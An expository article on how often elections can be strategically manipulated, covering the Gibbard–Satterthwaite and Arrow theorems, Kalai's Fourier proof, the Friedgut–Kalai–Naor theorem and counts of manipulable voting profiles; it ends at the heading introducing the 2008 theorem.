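# How often elections can be manipulated: the Friedgut–Kalai–Nisan theorem for three candidates and its extension to more

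## Strategic voting and the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better election result. A familiar example is a minor candidate's supporter who votes for the less bad of two front-runners. In the early 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a famous theorem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. They showed that practically every voting system gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to vote strategically. Their theorem doesn't establish whether such situations are common or very rare. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan gave the first general answer in 2008, for elections with three candidates. The extension to any number of candidates came in 2012 and required different methods.

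### A small election

Nine voters each rank three candidates, a, b and c, without ties. The election uses plurality, so the candidate with the most first places wins, and a tie goes to the tied candidate who comes first alphabetically.

| Number of voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 4 | b, a, c |
| 1 | c, b, a |

If everybody votes honestly, a and b tie at four first places each and a wins, which is the worst result for the last voter. If this voter had submitted the ranking b, c, a instead, b would have won by five to four.

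A *voting rule* is a function that takes every voter's full ranking of the candidates and returns one winner. A *profile* is the list of all the voters' rankings. With n voters and m candidates, each voter has m! possible rankings, so there are (m!)ⁿ profiles. The small election has 6⁹ = 10,077,696. A *manipulation* is a false ranking by one voter that yields a winner this voter truly prefers to the winner under honest voting. A profile is *manipulable* if at least one voter has a manipulation there. The profile in the table is manipulable, but only by its last voter. The supporters of a already have the winner they want, and the supporters of b can do no more for b because they already rank b first.

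By this definition, a voter can manipulate whenever a profitable lie exists with everyone else's ballot held fixed, whether or not the voter could know about it. A small change in the other ballots can remove the opportunity. If one supporter of b had voted for a instead, the honest count would be 5–3–1 and the last voter's switch would change nothing. Under plurality, a single ballot matters only close to a tie. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that any given voter can therefore manipulate on at most a share of profiles of order 1/√n.

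Rules that use more of the ballot have the same weakness. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives an example with the Borda count, which adds up each candidate's positions on the ballots and elects the candidate with the lowest total. One voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, and a second ranks them c, a, d, b. Candidate a has 1 + 2 = 3 points, c has 3 + 1 = 4, and a wins. But if the second voter submits c, d, b, a instead, a's total rises to 5, c's stays at 4, and c, the second voter's favourite, wins.

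### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable voting rule is immune to strategic voting. Gibbard proved this for systems that don't involve chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Satterthwaite published a quite different proof in 1975.

> If at least three candidates can win under a voting rule and the rule is not a dictatorship, at least one profile is manipulable.

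A candidate "can win" if the rule elects that candidate at some profile. A rule is a dictatorship if one voter always gets their favourite among the candidates that can win. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result as follows: every rule is manipulable, dictatorial, or restricted to at most two possible outcomes.

Dictatorships must be an exception because no voter can gain by lying. The dictator gets the best available candidate by voting honestly, and no other ballot has any effect. So the theorem is an equivalence for rules with three or more possible winners, which are free of manipulation exactly when they are dictatorial. Satterthwaite stated it this way, according to Eichinger (2009) in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*. A rule can depend on a single voter and still be open to manipulation. For example, if a rule always elects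 voter 1's *last* choice, voter 1 can gain by reversing their ranking.

The other exception covers rules with two possible winners. Suppose c is on the ballot but can never win, and the rule elects whichever of a and b the majority ranks higher. A voter who prefers a can help a only by honestly ranking a above b. This argument needs the rule to be monotone, meaning that a voter who moves one of the two candidates above the other can never thereby make that candidate lose. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, note that without monotonicity, a rule with two possible winners can be manipulated. Suppose, for example, that the rule elects whichever of a and b the minority prefers. If two voters prefer a and one prefers b, then b wins. But if one of a's supporters ranks b above a, then a becomes the minority's choice and wins.

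The theorem concerns rules that always return exactly one winner, so a rule must include a method for breaking ties. Gibbard argued in 1973 that it makes no sense to study manipulation under ties without saying how they will be broken. Breaking them by lot takes the rule outside the theorem, and some rules that use chance do resist manipulation, such as electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. But Gibbard proved in 1977 that every manipulation-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules that either depend on only one voter's ballot or restrict the winner to two fixed candidates, which correspond to the theorem's two exceptions.

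### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting between two candidates is safe from manipulation, so an obvious idea for three candidates is to hold a majority vote for each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this can fail. In the table below, a plus sign in the column "a over b" means that the voter ranks a above b, and a minus sign means the reverse. The other columns work the same way.

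| Voter | Ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | + | + | − |
| 2 | c, a, b | + | − | + |
| 3 | b, c, a | − | + | + |
| Majority | none | + | + | + |

The majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the group has no consistent ranking even though every voter has one. The six possible rankings of three candidates correspond to six of the eight triples of signs, and the other two, (+, +, +) and (−, −, −), are the two cycles.

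Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow asked whether some method other than majority could decide between each pair of candidates without this trouble. Call a method a *pairwise rule* if it decides each pair from the voters' rankings of that pair alone. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that where voters rank c must not affect the result between a and b. For three candidates, a pairwise rule amounts to three yes/no functions f, g and h, which take the first, second and third column of signs respectively and return one sign each. A candidate that the rule places above every other candidate is its *pairwise winner*. With three candidates, there is a pairwise winner unless the rule produces a cycle. With four, there can be both a winner and a cycle, because one candidate may beat three others that form a cycle.

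Plurality violates the independence condition, as the small election above shows. The last voter changed c, b, a to b, c, a. Both ballots rank b above a, yet moving c below b changed the winner from a to b. The manipulation relied on an "irrelevant" candidate, which is the first sign that Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's are connected.

Arrow's theorem, in its usual form, concerns pairwise rules on at least three candidates that respect unanimity: if all voters rank one candidate above another, so does the rule. Any such rule that does not simply copy one voter's ranking produces a cycle at some profile. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, stress this formulation because majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except freedom from cycles, so the theorem extends Condorcet's discovery from majority voting to every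 other rule of this kind.

Without the unanimity requirement, the pairwise rules on three candidates that never cycle are those that copy or reverse one voter's ranking, always put the same candidate on top, or always put the same candidate at the bottom. These are the trivial rules. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2018) gives the corresponding list for any number of candidates.

Mossel presents the proof for three candidates in the sign notation, where it takes only a few lines. Let x, y and z be the three columns of signs, so that the rule cycles exactly when f(x) = g(y) = h(z). Suppose voter 1 can change the outcome between a and b, and voter 2 can change the outcome between b and c. Then we can fix everyone else's signs in x so that f(x) depends only on x₁, and everyone else's signs in y so that g(y) depends only on y₂. We set z₁ = −y₁, and zᵢ = −xᵢ for all the other voters. Whatever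 x₁ and y₂ are, each voter's row contains both a plus and a minus, so each voter has a valid ranking. Since h(z) is already fixed, we can choose x₁ so that f(x) matches it and y₂ so that g(y) matches it, and the rule cycles.

A rule without cycles therefore cannot let two different voters influence two different pairs. If a single voter controls all three verdicts, checking the few cases shows that the rule either copies that voter's ranking or reverses it. Otherwise, voters can influence at most one pair, and the verdicts on the other two are constant. Those two verdicts must have opposite signs, because equal signs would allow the third pair to complete a cycle, so the candidate shared by the two constant pairs is always first or always last.

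One proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem uses Arrow's theorem. The argument is simplest when the voting rule never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. We compare a with b by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which of the two the voting rule elects. If the voting rule could not be manipulated, these comparisons would form a pairwise rule that has no cycles and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, the pairwise rule would have a dictator, and the same voter would be dictator of the voting rule.

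### Random votes and the distance between rules

Both theorems are statements about existence. Counting profiles takes a few more definitions.

A voting rule is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, so that shuffling the ballots among the voters never changes the winner. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is anonymous. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all candidates alike, so that renaming the candidates on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is not neutral, since a has an advantage over b. If voter 1's ballot breaks ties instead, the rule is neutral but not anonymous. Sometimes no rule can have both properties, as Condorcet's three ballots show. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Anonymity then requires the same winner as before, but neutrality requires a different one.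 With three candidates, this conflict occurs exactly when the number of voters is a multiple of three, by a general criterion that Mossel and Rácz quote from the economist Hervé Moulin.

*Impartial culture* is the assumption that each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly from all m! rankings of the m candidates. With three candidates and n voters, each voter holds any given ranking with probability 1/6, and all 6ⁿ profiles are equally likely. Real electorates do not behave like this, but under the assumption the probability of an event is the fraction of profiles in which it occurs. With three voters, for example, 12 of the 216 profiles give a majority cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18.

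The *distance* between two voting rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different winners. A rule's distance from a class of rules is its distance from the nearest member, and a rule is *ε-far* from the class if that distance is at least ε. With three candidates and a large electorate, plurality is at a distance of about two thirds from any dictatorship. One ballot hardly ever decides the result, so the winner is almost independent of any given voter's first choice. Since ties are rare and each candidate wins on about a third of the profiles, the winner matches that voter's first choice about one time in three. In a tiny electorate the distance is smaller because each ballot has more influence. With three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, it is 10/27, or 37 per cent. Plurality is also about one third away from the nearest rule with two possible winners, since such a rule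 never elects one of the three candidates, who wins about a third of the time under plurality.

Distance matters because a rule can fall outside the two exceptions and still be almost identical to one of them. Suppose voter 1 is a dictator over eight others except in one profile, where voter 1 ranks a, b, c, all the others rank b, c, a, and b wins. This rule is not a dictatorship, and all three candidates can win, so some profile must be manipulable. Of the 10,077,696 profiles, 17 are. One is the exceptional profile, where voter 1 can make a win by submitting a, c, b. In the other 16, voter 1 ranks a, b, c, seven of the others rank b, c, a, and the eighth has one of the two remaining rankings with b above a. That eighth voter can make b win by submitting b, c, a. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that rules very close to a dictatorship may behave like this, but add that all the prominent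 voting rules are far from one.

Arrow's theorem has the same limitation. As Mossel observes, for three candidates it guarantees a cycle only with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ, the probability of a single profile, which is negligible for a large electorate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem likewise guarantees one manipulable profile for both plurality and the doctored dictatorship, but does not show how many more there are.

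## Kalai's Fourier proof of Arrow's theorem for random votes (2002)

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a cycle. In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (2002), Gil Kalai derived an exact formula for the probability that a neutral pairwise rule on three candidates produces no cycle when votes are random. Together with a theorem that Kalai, Ehud Friedgut and Assaf Naor published the same year, the formula implies a much stronger result: cycles are rare only if the rule nearly copies or nearly reverses one voter's ranking.

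Fourier analysis splits a function into simple components and measures how much of the function each one accounts for. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) traces the use of Fourier analysis on yes/no functions to a 1988 paper by Kahn, Kalai and Linial.

### A voting function as a polynomial

A neutral pairwise rule uses one function f for all three pairs of candidates. The function takes n signs, one from each voter, and returns a sign. It is also *odd*, meaning that reversing every voter's sign reverses the result, so f(−x) = −f(x). Otherwise the result could depend on which candidate in a pair we named first. Examples include majority with an odd number of voters and the function that copies voter 1's sign.

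If we treat the signs as the numbers +1 and −1, f becomes a function on {−1,1}ⁿ, the set of all lists of n such numbers, and we can write it as a polynomial. For a majority of three voters, the polynomial is

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three signs are +1, this gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If one is −1, the first three terms add to 1/2 and the last term is also 1/2, so the sum is again 1.

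O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, constructs such polynomials by interpolation. For any fixed list a, multiply together the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 for all the voters. The product is 1 when x = a and 0 for every other list. If we multiply each of these products by the value f(a) and add them all up, we get a polynomial that agrees with f everywhere. When we expand it, every square xᵢ² equals 1 and disappears. What remains is a sum of products of distinct signs, with one possible product for each set S of voters:

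χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all voters i in S.

These products are the *characters*. The character of the empty set is the constant 1. Any other character is +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of voters in S have a minus sign. Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, takes as a starting point the fact that every function on {−1,1}ⁿ is a weighted sum of characters in exactly one way:

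f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x).

This sum is the *Fourier expansion* of f, and the number f̂(S) is its *Fourier coefficient* on S. For majority of three voters, the coefficient is 1/2 on each single voter, −1/2 on the set of all three, and 0 on the other four sets.

Characters are convenient because their averages are simple. When x is uniformly random, the signs are independent and each has average 0, so χ_S has average 0 for every non-empty S. The product of two characters χ_S and χ_T is the character of the set of voters who belong to exactly one of S and T, because the sign of any voter in both is squared, which gives 1. The product therefore has average 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise.

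Multiplying the expansion of f by χ_S and averaging leaves only one term, so f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x). For a single voter i, this is the probability that the outcome agrees with voter i minus the probability that it disagrees. A majority of three disagrees with voter 1 only when both other voters do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the coefficient is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. In general, f̂({i}) = 1 − 2d, where d is the distance between f and the function that copies voter i.

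Squaring the expansion and averaging removes all the cross terms and leaves the squared coefficients. Since f(x)² is always 1, we get *Parseval's identity*:

Σ_S f̂(S)² = 1.

The squared coefficients sum to 1, and O'Donnell calls f̂(S)² the *weight* of f on S. The weight at level k, written W_k, is the total weight on sets of exactly k voters. Majority of three has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4, while the function that copies one voter has W₁ = 1. An odd function has no weight at even levels, because reversing every vote changes the sign of f but doesn't change the character of a set with an even number of voters.

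### Correlated answers and noise stability

Under impartial culture, voter i's answers xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ to the questions "a over b?", "b over c?" and "c over a?" are each plus or minus with equal probability. The three answers are not independent. The answers xᵢ and yᵢ agree only if the voter's ranking is a, b, c or c, b, a, two of the six possible rankings. The average of xᵢyᵢ is therefore 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the other two pairs of answers have the same correlation. A voter who ranks a above b has probably placed b fairly low, and so is less likely to rank b above c.

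The columns x and y are related as if someone had copied x and reversed each sign independently with probability 2/3. In *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2008) uses the same model, with a smaller probability, for a two-party election in which some votes are recorded wrongly, and asks how often the true winner still wins. The *noise stability* of f at ρ is the average of f(x)f(y) when x is uniformly random and each yᵢ has correlation ρ with xᵢ, independently of the other voters. If each vote has a 1 per cent chance of being misrecorded, ρ is 0.98. The wrong candidate then wins 1 per cent of the time under a dictatorship and about 6.4 per cent under majority vote in a large electorate.

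To compute noise stability from the Fourier coefficients, we multiply the expansions of f(x) and f(y) and average each term χ_S(x)χ_T(y). If some voter belongs to exactly one of S and T, that voter's sign appears only once in the term, and the term averages to 0. If S = T, each voter in S contributes a factor ρ, so the term averages to ρ^|S|, where |S| is the number of voters in S. The noise stability at ρ is therefore Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

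### The probability of no cycle

A neutral pairwise rule cycles exactly when its three verdicts f(x), f(y) and f(z) are equal. For any three signs p, q and r, the sum pq + qr + rp is 3 if they are all equal and −1 if they are not. The expression (1 + pq + qr + rp)/4 is therefore 1 for a cycle and 0 otherwise. When we insert the three verdicts and average, the three products contribute equally, because each pair of columns has the same correlation. The probability of a cycle is therefore 1/4 plus 3/4 of the noise stability of f at −1/3. This gives Kalai's formula:

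Pr[no cycle] = 3/4 − 3/4 · Σ_S (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)².

For a dictator, all the weight is on one voter, the sum is −1/3, and the probability is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. For a majority of three voters, the sum is

3/4 · (−1/3) + 1/4 · (−1/27) = −7/27,

and the probability of no cycle is 3/4 + 7/36 = 17/18. This agrees with the direct count of profiles.

For majority with many voters, using the central limit theorem is easier than adding up the coefficients. The vote margins in x and y, divided by √n, behave like two normally distributed variables with correlation −1/3. By a formula Sheppard proved in 1899, two such variables have opposite signs with probability arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.608. When there is no cycle, exactly two of the three pairs of verdicts differ, so the probability of no cycle is 3/2 times this number, or about 0.912. Majority voting therefore cycles on about 8.8 per cent of profiles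 in a large electorate. O'Donnell credits the figure to Guilbaud, who stated it in 1952, and its first proof to Garman and Kamien.

| Function | W₁ | W₃ | Weight above level 3 | Probability of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one voter's sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of three voters | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.944 |
| Majority of many voters | 0.637 | 0.106 | 0.257 | 0.912 |
| Product of all signs, large odd number of voters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 |

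The function in the last row would be a strange voting rule, because any single voter can always reverse the result by changing their vote. It produces a cycle with probability about 1/4, the chance that three independent coin tosses all come up the same.

### Rare cycles and the weight on single voters

The table suggests that weight on single voters prevents cycles, and the formula confirms it. If we group the terms by level, the probability of no cycle becomes an average in which level k counts with weight W_k and has the value 3/4 − 3/4 · (−1/3)ᵏ. At level 1 this value is 1. At levels 3 and 5 it is 7/9 and 61/81, and at higher odd levels it falls towards 3/4. Any weight that is not on level 1 therefore has a value of at most 7/9, and

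Pr[no cycle] ≤ W₁ + 7/9 · (1 − W₁) = 7/9 + 2/9 · W₁.

Majority of three meets this bound exactly because it has no weight above level 3. If a rule cycles with probability p, the bound gives W₁ ≥ 1 − (9/2)p. A rule that cycles on 1 per cent of profiles must have at least 95.5 per cent of its weight on single voters.

If the rule never cycles, all its weight is on single voters, and f(x) is a sum of terms aᵢxᵢ. Reversing voter i's sign raises or lowers this sum by 2aᵢ. Since f only takes the values 1 and −1, each aᵢ must be 0, 1 or −1. The squares of the aᵢ add up to 1, so exactly one aᵢ is nonzero, and f copies or reverses that voter's sign. This proves Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, a computer-checked version of the argument, also assumes unanimity, which excludes the reversed dictator.

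The bound also limits any rule that gives all voters equivalent roles, meaning that for any two voters, some reshuffling of the ballots moves the first voter's ballot to the second and never affects the outcome. This condition is weaker than anonymity, and a two-stage election with equally large districts satisfies it. Under this condition, all single-voter coefficients have the same value c. Their sum nc is the average of f(x)(x₁ + … + xₙ), so |nc| is at most the average of |x₁ + … + xₙ|, which is close to √(2n/π) for large n. Hence W₁ = nc² is at most about 2/π, and the probability of no cycle is at most about 0.919.

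Kalai concluded that neutral rules of this kind produce a cycle with probability at least 0.0808 in a large electorate, slightly below the 0.088 of majority voting. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz later proved the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem. As O'Donnell explains, it implies that no rule can produce cycles noticeably less often than majority voting if each voter has only a small chance of deciding the result between two candidates.

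These numbers depend on impartial culture, but part of the argument still works without it. Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, allows any distribution in which voters are independent and each ranking is as likely as its reverse. The three correlations may then differ from −1/3 and from each other. If every ranking has a positive probability, neutral rules with equivalent voters still produce cycles with a probability above a fixed positive number, however many voters there are.

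### The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem

Rare cycles force W₁ to be close to 1. To conclude that f is close to a dictator, we also need to know that this weight isn't spread thinly over many voters. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002) proved this in *Boolean functions whose Fourier transform is concentrated on the first two levels*. For odd functions, the theorem is as follows.

> There is a constant K such that if W₁ ≥ 1 − δ, then f is within distance Kδ of a function that copies or reverses one voter's sign.

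The constant depends on neither f nor the number of voters. The original theorem also allows weight at level 0, in which case f may instead be close to a constant function, but an odd function has no weight at that level.

The theorem on functions with nearly all their weight on single voters is by Friedgut, Kalai and *Naor*, and the literature often calls it the FKN theorem. The same initials fit Friedgut, Kalai and *Nisan*, whose 2008 paper on manipulation Friedgut and colleagues cite as "FKN08" in their 2011 article.

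The 2002 paper contains several proofs. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor rewrote the first in *FKN, first proof, rewritten* (2021) because they found their original presentation cumbersome. Let ℓ(x) be the linear part of f, meaning the sum of the terms f̂({i})xᵢ, and suppose W₁ = 1 − δ. The average of f(x)ℓ(x) is W₁. Because f is always 1 or −1, this average can't exceed the average of |ℓ(x)|, which is therefore at least 1 − δ. The mean square of |ℓ(x)| is W₁, which is at most 1. A quantity whose average is this close to its root mean square must be nearly constant.

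A sum of many small independent terms, however, roughly follows a bell curve, for which the average absolute value is only √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the root mean square. The proof makes this precise with an inequality due to König, Schütt and Tomczak-Jaegermann. If the squares of the numbers aᵢ add up to 1, then the average of |Σ aᵢxᵢ| differs from √(2/π) by at most (1 − √(2/π)) times the largest |aᵢ|. So the average can be nearly 1 only if the largest |aᵢ| is nearly 1. When we rescale ℓ so that its squared coefficients add up to 1, the inequality shows that one coefficient has an absolute value of at least 1 − 5δ. Since f̂({i}) = 1 − 2d, f is within a distance of 3δ of that voter's sign or its reverse.

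This proof needs no further machinery. Another one, which Mossel presents in full, uses *hypercontractivity*, a tool that reappears throughout the later work on manipulation. It starts from the observation that ℓ(x) is close to f(x) on most inputs, so ℓ(x)² must usually be close to 1. Squaring ℓ gives

ℓ(x)² = W₁ + q(x), where q(x) = 2 Σ_{i<j} f̂({i}) f̂({j}) xᵢxⱼ.

Since W₁ is also close to 1, q(x) is usually close to 0. By Mossel's estimate, for small δ, q(x)² reaches 500δ on at most 1 per cent of inputs.

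The proof now needs a bound on the average of q(x)². In general, none would follow, because a quantity can be tiny on 99 per cent of inputs and enormous on the rest. Hypercontractivity rules this out for polynomials of low degree. If F is a polynomial of degree at most d in independent random signs, then

E[F⁴] ≤ 9ᵈ · (E[F²])²,

where E stands for the average. A function that is almost always tiny and occasionally enormous would have a fourth moment E[F⁴] far above this limit. O'Donnell proves the inequality by induction on the number of variables, splitting off one variable at a time.

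The polynomial q has degree 2, so the factor is 81. It follows that q(x)² exceeds one twentieth of its average on more than 1 per cent of inputs. Comparing this with the previous estimate shows that the average is at most 10,000δ. But the average of q(x)² is also equal to

2 · (W₁² − Σᵢ f̂({i})⁴).

Since this is small and W₁ is close to 1, the fourth powers of the single-voter coefficients add up to nearly 1. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so the largest square is at least the sum of the fourth powers. One coefficient is therefore close to 1 or −1.

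Descriptions of Kalai's theorem differ depending on which of these proofs the writer means. Friedgut and colleagues list hypercontractive inequalities among the tools behind the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, including Kalai's. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* says Kalai's proof for neutral rules uses only the most basic analytic tools, such as Parseval's identity.

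### Kalai's quantitative Arrow theorem

If a neutral rule cycles with probability p, then W₁ ≥ 1 − (9/2)p, so by the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem f is within distance (9/2)Kp of a dictator or its reverse. Equivalently, if f is at distance ε from the nearest dictator or reversed dictator, the rule cycles with probability at least 2ε/(9K), which is a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem.

> There is a constant C > 0 such that a neutral pairwise rule on three candidates cycles with probability at least Cε whenever its function f is ε-far from every function that copies or reverses one voter's sign.

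With K = 3, as in the first proof, we can take C = 1/14. The constant is better for rules close to a dictatorship. O'Donnell notes that the distance in the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem is at most δ/2 plus a term of order δ², which makes the probability of a cycle at least about 4ε/9 when ε is small.

The bound has the right order in ε. If f differs from voter 1's sign on a share ε of inputs, each of the three verdicts differs from voter 1's ranking with probability ε. A cycle requires at least one verdict to differ, so its probability is at most 3ε.

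The bound doesn't depend on the number of voters. Suppose a million people vote, but the rule takes the majority among voters 1, 2 and 3 and ignores everyone else. Its function is at distance 1/4 from voter 1's sign, and no voter's sign or its reverse is closer. The theorem guarantees cycles on at least 1/56 of profiles, and the true share is 1/18, as it was with three voters.

Kalai's theorem does not actually need full neutrality. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, in *Elections Can be Manipulated Often*, quote it for *balanced* rules, which may use three different functions f, g and h as long as each returns a plus on exactly half of all inputs. The probability of a cycle is then

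1/4 · (1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)]).

For balanced functions, each of the three averages is at least −1/3. If cycles are rare, all three averages must be close to that minimum, so each function has nearly all its weight on single voters. Mossel then applies the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem to each function and checks that all three follow the same voter. Keller showed that no bound proportional to ε can hold without the assumption of balance, though Mossel and Keller later proved weaker bounds for general rules.

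The 2008 manipulation proof uses the neutral case, in which any pairwise rule far from both a dictatorship and its reverse produces no pairwise winner on a fixed share of profiles.

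## How often can elections be manipulated? The question and the 2008 theorem

Kalai's theorem gives a lower bound on how often a pairwise rule produces cycles. The corresponding question for manipulation is what share of profiles is manipulable. Before 2008, researchers had counted such profiles for very small electorates and for a few families of rules, but nobody had a lower bound for voting rules in general.

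### Counting manipulable profiles

Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, compared rules by the number of profiles at which at least one voter can manipulate. Two voters and three candidates give 36 profiles, and the Borda count with alphabetical tie-breaking is manipulable at 14 of them. For comparison, Kelly sampled 50,000 of the about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ rules for this electorate that are non-dictatorial and let all three candidates win. A computer generated each rule by picking the winner at each profile at random. On average these rules were manipulable at 30.9 profiles, and only one of them did as well as the Borda count. With three voters, the Borda count is manipulable at 51 of 216 profiles, while random rules average 204.

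Most random rules would be absurd as voting methods, so Kelly also looked at rules that meet some sensible condition.

| Condition (two voters, three candidates) | Average number of manipulable profiles out of 36 |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9 |
| Anonymous | 30.6 |
| Neutral | 31.0 |
| Never elects a candidate whom both voters rank below some other | 16.5 |
| Moving the winner up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose | 13.4 |

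Treating the voters or the candidates alike makes almost no difference to how often a rule can be manipulated. Conditions that tie the result to what the voters want do help, and the Borda count looks ordinary compared with rules that meet them. The last average is the least certain, because Kelly could sample only 1,000 such rules and could not prove that the sampling was uniform.

Some rules have hardly any manipulable profiles. Maus, Peters and Storcken, in *Minimal Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, summarise a series of papers, begun in 2004, on how small the number can be. With three candidates and n voters, where n is at least three, a non-dictatorial rule under which every candidate can win has at least n manipulable profiles. One rule with exactly n elects a if all voters submit the ranking a, b, c. Otherwise it elects b if all voters rank b above c, and c if they don't.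 Manipulation is possible only when one voter has the ranking a, c, b and all the others have a, b, c. Then c wins, but that voter can get a elected by submitting a, b, c. With nine voters, 9 of the 10,077,696 profiles are manipulable.

Adding reasonable requirements raises the minimum only a little. If the rule must elect any candidate whom all voters rank first, the minimum is 2n − 1, or 17 for nine voters. Only near-dictatorships with a single exceptional profile, like the one described earlier, achieve it. If the rule must also be anonymous, the minimum is 2ⁿ − 2, or 510 for nine voters, which is less than one profile in 3ⁿ.

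The Council of the European Union occasionally uses a rule of this type, which keeps a fixed candidate, the status quo, unless all voters agree on a different first choice. In *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability*, Maus, Peters and Storcken show that when voters outnumber candidates, such rules are the least manipulable of the anonymous rules that depend only on first choices and allow any candidate to win. With three candidates and n voters, such a rule is manipulable on a share n/3ⁿ of profiles. Maus and colleagues nevertheless consider it too rigid for elections.

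Under each of these rules, either one voter nearly always decides the winner or one candidate nearly always wins. They are all very close to the exceptions in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so they leave open whether a rule far from those exceptions could also have exponentially few manipulable profiles.

The answer was no for the best-known rules. Pritchard and Wilson (2007), in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, studied rules that give candidates points for their position on each ballot. They worked out when a given group of voters can manipulate, then used a program to go through every way of distributing up to 150 voters among the six rankings. The table shows how often a group of at most the given size can change the result to one that all its members prefer, for 150 voters under impartial culture. Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last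 places.

| Rule | One voter | Up to ten voters | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 16.8% | 81.9% | 98.2% |
| Borda count | 10.1% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| Anti-plurality | 14.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution of votes. Pritchard and Wilson also tried *impartial anonymous culture*, which makes every division of the voters among the six rankings equally likely. Clear victories are more common under this assumption, and a single voter can manipulate plurality in only 2.9 per cent of elections and the Borda count in 2.0 per cent.

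Tie-breaking also affects how often a rule can be manipulated, especially in tiny electorates. Pritchard and Wilson break ties by lot, and with two voters they find the Borda count manipulable at 6 of the 36 profiles. Kelly found 14 with alphabetical tie-breaking, and the number rises to 18 if voter 1's ballot breaks ties.

A single voter can manipulate less often as the electorate grows. Assuming a conjecture about impartial culture, Slinko showed that for a large class of point-scoring rules, the share of profiles at which one voter can manipulate is at most a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. This is an upper bound for particular rules, and there was still no general lower bound.

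### Making manipulation hard to compute

Other researchers accepted that manipulable profiles exist and asked whether voters could find a false ballot that would help them. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick constructed a voting rule for which finding a manipulation is *NP-hard*. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which is used in many elections. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its next choice.

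Both results require the number of candidates to grow. A voter can try all five false ballots when there are three candidates, but with 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, too many to try one by one. Later papers showed that the problem can be NP-hard even with a fixed number of candidates if a coalition has to coordinate its ballots.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case: if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method works on every profile. The hard profiles may be rare, so a rule could be NP-hard to manipulate even though a voter with a computer could find a manipulation almost every time one exists. Computational hardness would protect elections in practice only if manipulation were hard on typical profiles.

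Early results on typical profiles gave little reason to hope for such protection. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2006, and Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein in 2006 and 2007, found that manipulation is usually easy for certain classes of rules. Friedgut and colleagues note that the average-case results of those years covered only such classes and dealt with coalitions rather than individual voters.

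The simplest way to attempt manipulation is to submit a random ballot. If this works reasonably often under a voting rule, then manipulating that rule can't be computationally hard on average. A lower bound on the success rate of random ballots would therefore show both how common manipulable profiles are and whether a voter needs any skill to exploit them.

### The 2008 theorem

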